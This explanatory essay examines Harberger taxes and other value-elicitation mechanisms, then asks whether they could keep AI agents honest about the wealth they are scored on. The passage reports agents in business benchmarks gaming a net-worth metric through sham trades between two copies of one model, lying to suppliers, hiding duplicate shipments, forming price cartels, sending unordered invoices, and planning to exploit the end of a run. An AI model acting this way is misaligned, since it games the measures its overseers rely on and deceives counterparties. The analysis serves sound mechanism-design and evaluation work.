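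Payment in shares also helps owners who are rich but short of cash. In Norway, which taxes wealth every year, owners usually pay from salaries and other liquid assets first, then from company dividends, and sell shares only as a last resort, according to *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026). When many owners have to sell, they push down the price for everyone. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) points out that foreign shareholders who don't owe the tax then bear part of its cost. A government that receives shares can wait for a better time to sell, but it will also push down the price if it sells a large block.

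A yearly tax paid in shares would gradually erode the owner's control. At 5 percent a year, a founder would keep only about 60 percent of her original stake after ten years. The government could accept shares without votes, but these would be worth less to most buyers. Founders may be willing to separate their financial stake from their voting control. KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* reports that before the vote on the measure, Meta announced a new class of shares that would let Mark Zuckerberg sell up to half of his financial stake and keep voting control.

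## Would it make an AI agent's reported wealth truthful?

A Harberger tax would not make an AI agent report its wealth truthfully if the agent's score counted declared values in full. At any tax rate below 100 percent, the agent would raise its score by declaring more, and the forced sale would not prevent this. The scheme can work if the score depends only partly on the declaration, but the tax then has to be far higher than it would be to make an ordinary owner report truthfully.

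### Why anyone would score an agent on wealth

Business decisions are hard to judge one at a time. An agent may order stock that sells weeks later, at a price that depends on its advertising and on what competitors did in the meantime. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks AI agents by their net worth at the end of a simulation in which they run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells abroad. Wealth can also serve as the reward in training. In *Quenching Speculation in Quantum Markets via Entangled Neural Traders* (2026), eight simulated traders learn to maximise their cash plus the market value of the stock they hold.

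Most businesses own things besides cash. *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, counts unsold products at their wholesale purchase price. *RetailBench* (2026) includes stock and pending orders in a shop's final net worth. A fixed rule such as using the wholesale price is good enough for cans of drink, but it would be much less useful for an unusual building, and a company might be tempted to ask its agent for a value instead.

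Even the purchase price is an unreliable measure of an asset's value when an agent can influence what it pays. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran the farms, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee trade. In one experiment, the researchers threatened to replace the agents running the two rival roasters unless each earned a net income of $8,000 in 30 days, more than any model had earned without a target. Each firm's unsold stock was recorded at the price the firm had paid for it.

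When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the two agents found a way to use this rule. In one run, each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each booked a profit of almost $12,000 and held a kilogram of coffee recorded at $12,000. One then turned down real orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the expensive kilogram.

Inflated trades of this kind took place in six of 12 runs, including all three in which Astra faced another Astra. When Sugiura and colleagues wrote stock down to recent market prices at the end of each run, such trades took place in only one of 12. But the two Astra agents then began to influence the market price. Near the end, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

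The experimenters had explicitly threatened these agents, and they saw no misconduct when they set no target. Adding one sentence that warned of an audit or forbade fraud also eliminated the inflated trades. Still, a company that rewards measured wealth can't assume that its agent won't manipulate the measurement.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a Harberger tax on an AI agent's reported wealth. The nearest published scheme is Corn and Rožman's prediction market, which taxes traders' lots and doesn't concern AI agents. The analysis here is therefore an original extension of the ordinary taxpayer's calculation, and nobody has tested it experimentally.

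### Why the forced sale stops working

Take an agent whose score is its cash plus the declared value of everything it still owns. If it declares p for an asset and a buyer comes, it receives p in cash. If nobody comes, the score includes the asset at p. It pays a tax of τp either way, so the asset adds

p(1 − τ)

to its score. The sale probability has dropped out of the formula, and so has the asset's true value. At a tax rate of 5 percent, every extra dollar the agent declares adds 95 cents to its score. The forced sale would still punish it for declaring too little, but it has no reason to do that. A high declaration keeps buyers away, and if someone did pay it, the agent would really have the money. Only the tax restrains it.

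The agent can keep raising its declared value until it runs out of cash to pay the tax. Suppose it has 100 in cash and an old desk worth 50. If it declares 50, it pays 2.50 in tax and scores 147.50. If it declares 2,000, it pays its entire 100 in tax and scores 2,000. An agent with a valuable painting and 100 in cash could also score 2,000, so the score would depend only on how much cash each had at the start. A lower tax allows more exaggeration. At 1 percent, both would score 10,000.

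The agent would also run the business badly, because each dollar of cash supports 20 dollars of declared value. Selling a machine worth 100 for 30 would let it add 600 to its declaration for the desk. Borrowing 100 would let it add 2,000, which raises its score by 1,900 after the company subtracts the debt.

The tax would have been a small expense for the coffee roasters too. Each held its $12,000 kilogram for about three weeks, so a tax of 5 percent a year would have cost it less than $40.

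A cap on the score would limit how much agents overstate their wealth. *StoreBench* (2026), which trains and tests agents that run online shops, bases 70 percent of the final score on growth in net assets, but growth beyond a set amount does not raise the score. If declared values counted towards that growth, an agent could declare just enough to reach the cap, and every agent with enough cash would report the same success.

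People can have this incentive too, like the token holder in the FTX example who borrowed against her declaration. Someone who had to buy similar assets at her own declared price would be more careful about overstating it, but a forced sale doesn't require her to buy anything.

### How high the tax would have to be

The company can make overstatement less attractive by giving declared values less weight. For example, at the end of the period it could sell a randomly chosen half of the agent's unsold assets, count what they fetch, and use the declared values for the rest. The score weight (λ) is the weight on an unsold asset's declared value, and in this example it averages 0.5. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, is on the asset's true value, which here means the price the company can sell it for.

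The agent's expected payoff from an asset is now

q(p) × p + (1 − q(p)) × [λp + (1 − λ)v] − τp

If the agent declares one dollar more, it gains that dollar when a buyer takes the asset, which happens with probability q. When nobody does, it gains λ dollars. It pays τ dollars more in tax in both cases. It also becomes slightly less likely to sell, but at p = v this costs nothing, because selling the asset and keeping it add the same amount to the score. The agent therefore has no reason to move away from the true value when

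τ = q(v) + λ(1 − q(v))

When λ is zero, this is the ordinary condition that the tax rate must equal the sale probability. The table shows the tax rate that makes honest declaration optimal for an asset with a 5 percent sale probability.

| Score weight on the declared value | Tax rate needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 28.75% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 90.5% |
| 1 | 100% |

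In the last row, the agent loses a dollar in tax for every dollar it adds to its declaration, so it scores the same for any figure it can afford to declare and has no incentive to choose the true one.

For weights below 1, honesty really is the best choice. In Weyl and Zhang's picture of the owner as a trader, an agent scored on its declaration has one more customer. The company in effect buys a share λ of whatever buyers leave, and it always accepts the agent's price. The payoff can then take the same form as in Weyl and Zhang's proof:

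(p − v)(q(p) + λ(1 − q(p)) − τ) + (1 − τ)v

At the honest rate, the product at the start is zero when p = v and can't be positive at any other declaration, for the same reasons as before.

The formula also implies that the tax rate τ must be at least the score weight λ. At a very high price no buyer comes, so q is zero and each extra declared dollar gains the agent λ − τ. If τ is below λ, the agent does best to declare as much as it can pay tax on. With a 5 percent tax, the company could therefore give declarations a weight of at most 5 percent without rewarding such overstatement.

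A rate above that minimum still has to be very precise. When λ is below 1, the agent behaves like an ordinary owner who pays a tax rate of

(τ − λ) / (1 − λ)

With a score weight of 0.5, each percentage point of tax above 50 percent therefore has the effect of two points. In the earlier example, the owner valued an asset at 120, and a buyer with a value between 0 and 200 came in one period out of ten. The next table gives the agent's best declaration for that asset when λ is 0.5.

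| Tax rate | Best declaration |
|---|---|
| 49% | As much as it can pay tax on |
| 50% | 160 |
| 51% | 140 |
| 52% | 120 |
| 53% | 100 |
| 55% | 60 |
| 58% | 0 |

The tax rate at which the agent declares nothing is only eight percentage points away from the rate at which it declares the price an untaxed seller would name. The company would need a very good estimate of the sale probability to set a rate near the middle of that range. If the company adapted Plassmann and Tideman's tax schedule to tax each extra declared dollar at q(p) + λ(1 − q(p)), it would not need to know the asset's value. But the agent would pay about 64 in tax on the asset worth 120, compared with 8.40 for an ordinary owner facing the same buyers.

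An agent may also lack the cash to pay the tax on an honest declaration. At a rate of 52.5 percent, the tax on an asset declared at its true value of 100 is 52.50. An agent with only 21 in cash could declare at most 40. The company could solve this by subtracting the tax from the score instead of collecting it in cash. Cash would then no longer limit what the agent could declare, so if the company set the rate even slightly below the score weight, the agent could gain by declaring an arbitrarily high value.

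The high rate would also discourage investment. By the same reasoning as for an ordinary owner, the agent would turn down any improvement that cost more than 47.5 cents per dollar of value it added. A general Harberger tax also leads outside buyers to reduce their offers, but this one would not, because the company would be taxing only its own agent.

### Overstating at the last minute

These calculations cover a single period. Many tests run for months of simulated time and score the agent only at the end, so it can choose when to overstate.

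Suppose the final score counts declared values in full and the tax is 5 percent per period. An agent that overstates an asset by 1,000 from beginning to end pays an extra 50 in every period. Over ten periods this costs 500, so the agent comes out 500 ahead. After 20 periods it breaks even, and after 30 it has lost 500. A constant overstatement pays as long as

nτ < 1

where n is the number of periods.

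A long run doesn't prevent overstatement, because the agent can wait until the end. It can declare the truth for 29 periods, then overstate its wealth by 1,000 in the last one and pay only 50 in extra tax. To remove the gain, the company would have to charge 100 percent in the final period. Collecting the tax daily, as with Geo Web's digital land, makes the problem much worse. At 5 percent a year, an agent with 100 in cash could pay one day's tax on a declared 730,000.

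AI agents seem to notice when a run is about to end. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market in which AI sellers depended on their reputations, and looked for signs that they planned to exploit the market's weaknesses. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the run, while 43 percent showed signs of exploiting the opening rounds, before buyers had learned whom to trust, and 16 percent showed signs of exploiting the delay before a bad reputation hurt them. These figures describe intentions to cheat customers, so they are only indirect evidence about valuations, but an agent that overstates its wealth on the last day would be using the same opportunity.

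The company could instead score the average declaration over the whole run, or pick the scoring period at random and keep it secret. Either way, with a 5 percent tax, overstating by 1,000 in one of ten periods adds 100 to the score on average and costs 50 in tax, so the agent still gains. In one of 30 periods, it adds only about 33, so the agent loses. A long run therefore discourages overstating again, but only if it lasts more than 20 periods. Averaging also gives little credit for wealth that the agent actually built up near the end.

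The rules could also freeze declarations before the scoring date. If the agent can't change its declaration for the last five periods, an overstatement of 1,000 costs 250 instead of 50. The freeze would have to last 20 periods to remove the gain, and by then an honest declaration might be badly out of date.

If the agent is scored on growth in its reported wealth, it gains from declaring a low value at the start as well as a high one at the end. If an asset is worth 100, the agent could declare it at 40 on the first day and 200 on the last, and report growth of 160 without having done anything. The forced sale makes the low figure risky, since someone could buy the asset for 40, but it doesn't deter the high one.

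### Does the agent have a true value to reveal?

A deeper objection is that some agents have no reservation price for a tax to reveal. Weyl and Zhang assume that the seller knows what the asset is worth to her before she names a price, and that naming the price doesn't change that value. This is reasonable for the owner of the printing workshop, because losing it would mean losing her premises and her familiar address, whatever price she had declared.

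By contrast, if an agent responds only to measured wealth and the score counts declarations in full, its reservation price follows its declaration. A desk declared at 2,000 is worth 2,000 to the agent, so it would refuse an offer of 1,900. If it had declared 300, it would accept 310 for the same desk. This is why v disappeared from the payoff p(1 − τ), and why even a tax of 100 percent only makes the agent indifferent. No tax rate can give the agent a reason to reveal v, because v has no effect on its score.

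An agent can have a reservation price without having feelings about its property, for the same reason an art dealer can. The dealer may have no attachment to a painting and still refuse to sell it for less than $5,000, because she expects a customer to pay that next month. Her reservation price comes from money she expects to receive later, which doesn't depend on what she declares today.

Suppose an agent has a delivery van that earns 10 a month in cash. In 12 months, the company will score the agent on cash alone, and the van will sell for 50. Ignoring interest, the agent would lose 170 by giving up the van today, so its reservation price is 170. With one month left, its reservation price is only 60, though another owner who planned to keep the van for years might still value it at 150. The agent's declaration could therefore be honest but reflect only what the van is worth to someone who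 doesn't care what happens after the scoring date.

The objection is therefore decisive when the score counts declarations in full, and weaker when real results also affect it. But with a score weight below 1, the formula also counts the asset's true value, and a company that already knew that value wouldn't need to ask for a declaration. To find it out, the company has to sell some of the assets, have them valued, or wait to see what they earn. If it sells half of them at random, those sales provide most of the incentive to declare honestly, and the company also loses assets it may have wanted to keep.

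It also matters whether a real agent responds only to its score. In the coffee experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same targets as its rival but never joined an inflated trade. When the target was revenue, it rejected such a proposal because the sales would have had no economic substance. An agent like that might value assets honestly without any tax. The tax has the least effect on agents that care only about their score, and those are the agents that most need restraining.

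### Counting only cash

The company could avoid the problem by scoring the agent only on cash it has received. The score weight on declarations is then zero. The agent can still declare 2,000 for the old desk, but this earns it nothing and costs it tax.

Several tests already score agents this way. *Vending-Bench 2* no longer counts unsold products, as the original test did. Andon Labs, which runs it, tells the agent that only its bank balance after a year matters. The company made the change so that agents would know exactly what to aim for, and doesn't mention inflated valuations. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gives an agent $1 million and a fictional software company to run for 500 days, then grades it on its remaining cash. *YC-Bench* (2026) defines the reward as the change in a company's funds.

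An agent could inflate even its cash balance by borrowing, leaving bills unpaid, or taking money for orders it never shipped. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) therefore cancels unshipped orders, deducts the cost of returns and waits for the remaining payments to settle before counting the cash. Counting cash also doesn't help if an accomplice supplied it through a sham sale.

A more basic drawback is that anything the agent still owns on the scoring date adds nothing to its score. For example, a building might sell for $60,000 this week or $100,000 after a six-month search for a buyer. If the company scores the agent next week, the agent will sell now, gaining $60,000 and losing the company $40,000. A Harberger tax wouldn't correct this, because near the scoring date the agent's reservation price for a building it can't sell in time is close to zero, so an honest declaration would be close to zero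 too.

Investment suffers for the same reason. A machine that costs 1,000 and brings in 300 a year for ten years is a good purchase for most companies. An agent scored on cash after two years would lose 400 by buying it. If the agent were scored after four years, it would gain 200, so a longer run helps, but some investments will always pay off later still. The agent might also stop maintaining equipment or training staff as the scoring date approached.

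Over a very short period, an agent may do best by doing almost nothing. In late 2026 Andon Labs had three AI models start five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and ranked them by average profit after 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business, mainly because it spent more on advertising. Its worst result in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* was a funeral programme business that made two sales and lost $503.

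Some of Fable's spending may have been wasteful, and some might have paid off in a longer test, but we can't tell which from its profit after three days. The test was also small, and Astra turned away customers partly because it read a delivery rule very literally. Caution matters less in the simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, where an agent has time to earn back what it spends. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 there on average.

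A compromise is to count unsold assets at a low value fixed in advance. *StoreBench* counts stock only at its salvage value. Pan and colleagues count stock at 85 percent of its cost and money owed by customers at 97 percent, then subtract debts in full. Under their rule, an agent that buys $10,000 of stock on the last day loses $1,500, so it gains nothing by stocking up before the count. It also has less reason to dump its stock, because the stock keeps most of its value in the score.

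The 85 percent figure is reliable because the simulator will buy stock at that price at any time. A real company has no such buyer for an unusual building, which might be worth twice its cost or almost nothing. The rule also relies on honest purchase prices. In Business Arena, the competing shops follow fixed scripts, so they can't conspire with the agent. In the coffee trade, the rule would still have valued each kilogram bought for $12,000 at $10,200.

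The company can wait to finish scoring the agent until it has sold the remaining assets in the normal way, and then add the sale proceeds to the score. The agent would have no reason to rush a sale or exaggerate what the assets are worth. But a building might take a year to sell, and a stake in a private firm might take ten. A company that is training an agent, or deciding whether to keep using it, usually needs the score sooner.

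The company could still collect declarations for its own accounts while scoring the agent on cash. With a suitable tax and enough time left in the run, the agent would then have the same reasons to be honest as an ordinary owner. This holds only while the declarations bring the agent no other benefit. If the company gave larger budgets to agents that declared more wealth, and a larger budget helped an agent earn more cash, agents would again gain by overstating their wealth.

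## What if the agent can influence the buyers, the records or the currency?

A forced sale tests a declared value only if the buyers are independent of the owner and have their own money. The owner must also be unable to alter the register, get the tax back or change the currency. Most homeowners meet these conditions, since they can't print dollars or rewrite the tax roll. An AI agent may not meet them, because companies often give agents control of accounts and of other agents. Faisal reports, for example, that each business in Andon Labs' 77-hour test had a bank account, a debit card and the ability to create sub-agents.

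### Selling to an accomplice

A company that distrusts its agent's declarations might count an asset only at a price that someone has paid. The agent can get around this with a sham sale, selling the asset to itself or an accomplice to create a price record. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with 100 in cash and a desk worth 50, secretly controls a second account holding 2,000. The tax is again 5 percent a year.

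| Step | Agent's cash | Second account | Last price paid for the desk | Agent's measured wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 2,000 | 50 | 150 |
| The second account buys the desk | 2,100 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| The agent buys it back | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| The agent pays a year's tax | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

An honest agent would have ended with 147.50. The sham sale cost only the tax, which falls to about 27 cents if the company charges it daily and the agent waits until the day before scoring. Two accomplices who each own something don't need the 2,000, because they can sell to each other at the same inflated price and the payments cancel out, as the two coffee roasters did at $12,000 a kilogram.

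Counting only cash wouldn't prevent this. The agent could stop after the first sale, report 2,100 in cash, and buy the desk back once the company had finished scoring. If we ignore the yearly tax, the two sales add 1,950 to the agent's measured wealth, so a fee on every sale would have to be nearly 49 percent of the price to remove the gain. A fee that high would also stop most honest sales.

A better remedy is for the company to sell the desk itself and keep the money. An accomplice who bids 2,000 then has to pay the company 2,000. This fails if the accomplice is another of the company's agents, because the company is then paying itself. It also fails if the agent secretly repays the accomplice with company money, for instance by overpaying for supplies.

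### Sham sales in digital markets

Sham trading is common in some markets where one person can open many accounts. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) estimated that it made up an average of over 70 percent of trading volume on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Columbia University estimated an average of 25 percent over three years on Polymarket, a prediction market. The researchers did not suggest that Polymarket itself was responsible.

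Non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, are a closer comparison because each one is unique. *NFT Wash Trading* (von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) examined the 52 largest collections up to November 2021 and found suspicious patterns in about 2 percent of sales, which it considers a lower bound. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) confirmed 12,413 cases of sham trading worth $3.4 billion in total. About 97 percent of that volume was on one marketplace, LooksRare, where sham trades made up 85 percent of all trading. *NFT Bubbles* (2023) estimated the share of sham trading at about 2 percent on OpenSea, another marketplace, and much higher elsewhere. A company that relied on recorded sale prices would therefore need to know a lot about the marketplaces where the sales took place.

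These figures measure fake volume, not inflated prices. Some traders may only have wanted to make a collection look popular. Von Wachter and colleagues concluded that people probably did much of the trading by hand, because most suspicious sales alternated between a few addresses.

A program can also learn to manipulate a market price. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a small neural network to trade one asset in a simulated market with 20,000 investors who followed recent price trends. They rewarded it only for its portfolio's final return, and the simulation let it push up the price by buying and selling at the same time. The network settled into a cycle of about 26 days of heavy buying, 38 days of sham trading, 130 days of selling and 28 days of waiting. It earned an average of 38 percent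 over 2,000 trading days.

However, the network's profit did not come from the sham trades. It earned slightly more when Zhou and colleagues removed the trades' effect on the price. The experiment shows that a reward for final wealth can produce sham trading, but the designers had made such trades available in this market.

### When the tax comes back

The tax is the only cost of the sham sale in the example, so an agent that gets its tax back can overstate for nothing. Getting back a small part of it can be enough. If a share r of the agent's tax returns to it, the rate it really pays is

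τ(1 − r)

In the earlier example with a score weight of 0.5 and a sale probability of 5 percent, the honest tax rate was 52.5 percent. If a tenth of the tax comes back to the agent, it effectively pays 47.25 percent. That is less than the 0.5 weight on its declaration, so the agent gains by declaring as much as it can pay tax on. The company would have to raise the rate to about 58.3 percent to make the agent declare honestly again.

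Suppose the company divides the tax equally among the budgets of ten agents, and each agent values a dollar of budget as much as a dollar of cash. An agent that overstates alone gets back a tenth of its extra tax. If all ten overstate by 1,000 at a 5 percent rate, each pays an extra 50 and gets an extra 50 back, so overstating doesn't raise any agent's net tax.

The company could pay the money to a different group of agents, as DeSantis and colleagues did with their human sellers, but two groups could then agree to overstate their values for each other's benefit. It is safer to keep the tax out of the agents' budgets altogether, or to pay each agent a fixed sum that doesn't depend on anyone's declaration.

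### Changing the currency

Suppose a company's agents trade with each other in internal credits, and one of them can issue more. If that agent doubles the number of credits everyone holds, buyers will pay twice as many credits for any asset, and an owner who honestly declared 120 will honestly declare 240. The sale probability doesn't change, so the same tax rate still makes honesty the best choice. Measured wealth doubles even though every declaration is true and no asset has become more useful.

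Debt makes the effect larger. An agent with assets of 1,000 and a fixed debt of 500 has a net wealth of 500. After prices double, its assets are worth 2,000 and it still owes 500, so its net wealth has tripled to 1,500. Some of this gain is real, unlike the increase from higher declarations, and it comes from whoever lent the credits.

An agent that can't issue the currency may still be able to influence its exchange rate. Suppose the agent declares its assets at 10,000 tokens, and the company converts this into dollars at the price of the latest trade, currently $1 per token. The agent then sells ten tokens to an accomplice for $3 each. Its measured wealth rises from $10,000 to $30,000, but its tax doesn't rise if it pays in tokens. FTX's thinly traded tokens were open to the same kind of abuse.

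The company can prevent this by keeping declarations, taxes and scores in a major currency such as the dollar. No agent running a single business could noticeably change the dollar's value.

### Buyers who agree not to buy

Buyers can also undermine the scheme by declining to buy underpriced assets, which makes it safe for owners to understate values. This matters for an ordinary Harberger tax, where a low declaration reduces the owner's tax. Suppose two agents each own an asset worth 100 to either of them, and nobody else wants the assets. The annual tax is 5 percent of the declared value. If both declare 20 and neither buys the other's asset, each saves 4 a year.

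Either agent could break the agreement by buying the other's asset for 20 and gain 80 immediately. If it discounts the future at 5 percent, saving 4 a year for ever is also worth 80, so it would do equally well by keeping the agreement. With a tax of 10 percent, the savings are worth 160 and the agreement holds. But in a group of five, an agent that broke the agreement could buy four assets and gain 320, so the agreement would last only if the tax were above 20 percent. Copies of one model with a shared goal wouldn't face this problem, because none of them would gain by breaking the agreement.

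Experiments with AI sellers have tested a related form of cooperation called tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with the first claimed experiment of this kind on language models that were not instructed to collude. Their agents charged more than the competitive price under a range of prompts.

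*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such collusion breaks down. The agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly and were shown their own sales and profits, but not how demand worked. Prompts told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted ones to focus on the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
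|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents using models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Three agents raised prices even more than two did, but took longer. Five didn't collude reliably. Patient agents also failed to sustain high prices against an older kind of program that learns by trial and error. A company that wants independent buyers should therefore use several, with different goals and designs. Using a larger and a smaller version of the same model isn't enough, because in these tests the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

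The information that agents receive also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. Competition should push the price down almost to cost. Agents that set a new price every period after seeing the full price history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. The researchers conclude that checking an agent's model and prompt would not be enough to predict its pricing.

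A Harberger tax needs a public register of declared values, which would give agents much the same information that helped these sellers collude. Agents might use it to coordinate on not buying, but that is an inference, since these experiments involved sellers and no forced sale.

AI traders can make prices more accurate, too. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market for one asset whose true value the researchers controlled. The price followed that value more closely as well-informed language-model agents replaced traders who contributed only random noise. But buyers built on the same model would probably share its mistakes, so ten offers from them for an unusual building might give the company little more information than one.

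### Invented prices and unpaid invoices

The company, or someone else the agent can't influence, has to keep the register. The agent must not be able to change past entries. The same figure must also count for the tax, the forced sale and the score, or the agent could report a low value for tax and a high one for its score. But even a secure register is unreliable if the agent supplies false information.

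In simulated businesses, some agents do invent prices. In early 2025 the best model on the original *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a net worth of about $2,218 over five runs and sold nothing in its worst run. On the newer, cash-only version, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol over six runs.

All three of the newly tested models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, which the supplier then matched. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made up the false one. Grok 4.7 also adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A company that asked such an agent what it had paid for an asset or how much stock it held could easily get a false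 answer.

The same agents compete in Vending-Bench Arena, where they run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there, and the price of bottled water then rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. These agreements often don't last: in a later game, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

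Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 in real money and a computer each and told them to make as much as they could in 72 hours. Its report, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), states that they earned nothing from customers. Grok 4.5 paid itself $5, which the experimenters left out of its revenue. It may only have been testing the payment system, but an automatic count would have recorded the payment as a sale.

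Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The experimenters cancelled the invoices, but if they had counted money owed by customers at 97 percent of face value, as Business Arena does, the invoices would have added almost $12,000 to Qwen's measured wealth.

No agent in these experiments was shown creating a copy of itself to buy its assets or inflating a currency to raise its score, so these behaviors remain predictions based on incentives. A more capable agent would probably find such methods more easily, and could make a sham sale harder to detect by spreading it over many accounts and small price rises.

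But newer models have not consistently behaved worse. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Good behaviour in one test is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, yet the same model made the inflated coffee trades.

In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. They speculated that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what did the most harm, and warned against reading too much into one test. The coffee experiments fit that explanation, since a one-sentence warning of an audit ended the inflated trades. An agent confident that it could deceive the auditor might ignore the warning.

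## Do other ways of eliciting value work better?

Several other methods work better for an ordinary owner because they don't require a tax rate that matches the chance of a sale. But if an agent's score counts its own declarations, most of them fail for the same reason as the Harberger tax. To check an agent that gains by overstating values, a company does better to sell a random sample of its assets or have an independent expert value them. A duty to buy at the declared value can also help, but only with interchangeable goods.

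| Device | Misstatement it makes costly | What the designer must know | Suits unique assets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sells if a randomly drawn price reaches her declared value | Both kinds | A range of prices that includes the true value | Yes |
| One partner names a price, and the other buys or sells at it | Both kinds, if the partners have similar knowledge and cash | Nothing about the value | Yes, if two people own the asset |
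| The owner must buy as well as sell at her declared value | Both kinds | Which assets are identical | No |
| The government pays the owner's price, or leaves her with a higher tax and a penalty for selling for less | Mainly overstatement | The market value | Partly |
| Declared values set both contributions to fire insurance and payouts | Both kinds, if owners are cautious | That every building is equally likely to burn | Yes |
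| The company sells a random sample of the assets | Both kinds | Nothing about the value | Rarely |
| An independent expert values the asset | Both kinds | Who has the knowledge and no stake in the answer | Yes, roughly |

### A randomly drawn price

Experimental economists often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in 1964. The owner declares a value, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or above her declared value, she sells at that price. Otherwise she keeps the asset.

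An owner with a real reservation price does best to declare it. Let r be the drawn price:

- If she declares more than v, this changes the outcome only when r is at least v but below p. She then keeps an asset worth v that she could have sold for r, and loses r − v.
- If she declares less than v, this changes the outcome only when r is at least p but below v. She then sells an asset worth v for r, and loses v − r.

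In every other case, the outcome is the same as if she had been honest. Honesty therefore never leaves her worse off, and it leaves her strictly better off on average if the price can fall anywhere in the range. Her declaration determines whether she sells but not how much she receives, so the designer doesn't need a balancing tax.

Suppose the printing workshop is worth $100,000 to its owner and the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200,000. Declaring $140,000 costs her $4,000 on average, while declaring $110,000 costs her only $250.

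The procedure can be expensive for the buyer. Half of the drawn prices are above $100,000, and these average $150,000. If the buyer can resell the workshop for only $90,000, he loses an average of $30,000 per draw. He could reduce his average loss to $300 per owner by holding a draw for only one owner in 100, but overstating the value by $40,000 would then cost the workshop's owner only $40 on average.

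The proof also requires that v does not depend on p, which fails for an agent whose score counts the declared value of whatever it keeps. If the agent declares $1 million for the workshop, no price in the range reaches that figure, so the agent keeps the workshop and adds the full $1 million to its score. A Harberger tax would at least limit the agent to declaring a value it could afford to pay tax on.

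Suppose the company caps declarations at $200,000 and uses a score weight of λ for the declared value of an unsold asset. The agent's best declaration, up to the cap, is then

p = v(1 − λ) / (1 − 2λ)

For the workshop, the agent declares $112,500 at a weight of 0.1, $150,000 at 0.25, and the maximum at one-third or more.

The company could correct this with a tax, and it would know the right tax schedule because it draws the prices itself. The tax on each extra declared dollar should equal λ times the chance that the drawn price is below the declaration. With a weight of 0.1, an honest agent would pay $2,500 in total on the workshop, much less than under a Harberger tax. But the score would still give a weight of 0.9 to the true value, which the company would have to find out another way.

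People don't always answer honestly even when the proof applies to them. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that sellers' stated prices tend to depend on the top price in the range, which should make no difference. In an experiment described in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation* (Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick, 2026), sellers asked for more each time the researchers raised the top price, although the item's value to the sellers stayed the same.

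According to *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, buyers' answers also vary with the range of prices, and other researchers have suggested that the procedure briefly changes what people want. That explanation is more plausible for a coffee mug than for Palma and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers set the item's value. Confusion seems more likely there, and answers slightly off the true value cost very little. An AI agent that can work out the best answer might make fewer mistakes.

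### When one partner names the price

Partnership contracts often include a buy-or-sell clause, also known as a Texas shootout. If two partners who each own half of a business want to separate, one names a price for a half share. The other must either sell his half or buy hers at that price. Courts enforce these clauses, as Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Business Court Grants Summary Judgment And Enforces "Texas Shootout" Buy-Sell Clause* (2026) reports.

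Suppose a half share is worth $700,000 to the partner who names the price. If she names $800,000, he may sell her his half, and she overpays by $100,000. If she names $600,000, he may buy hers for $100,000 less than it is worth to her. She can be sure of avoiding a loss only if she names $700,000.

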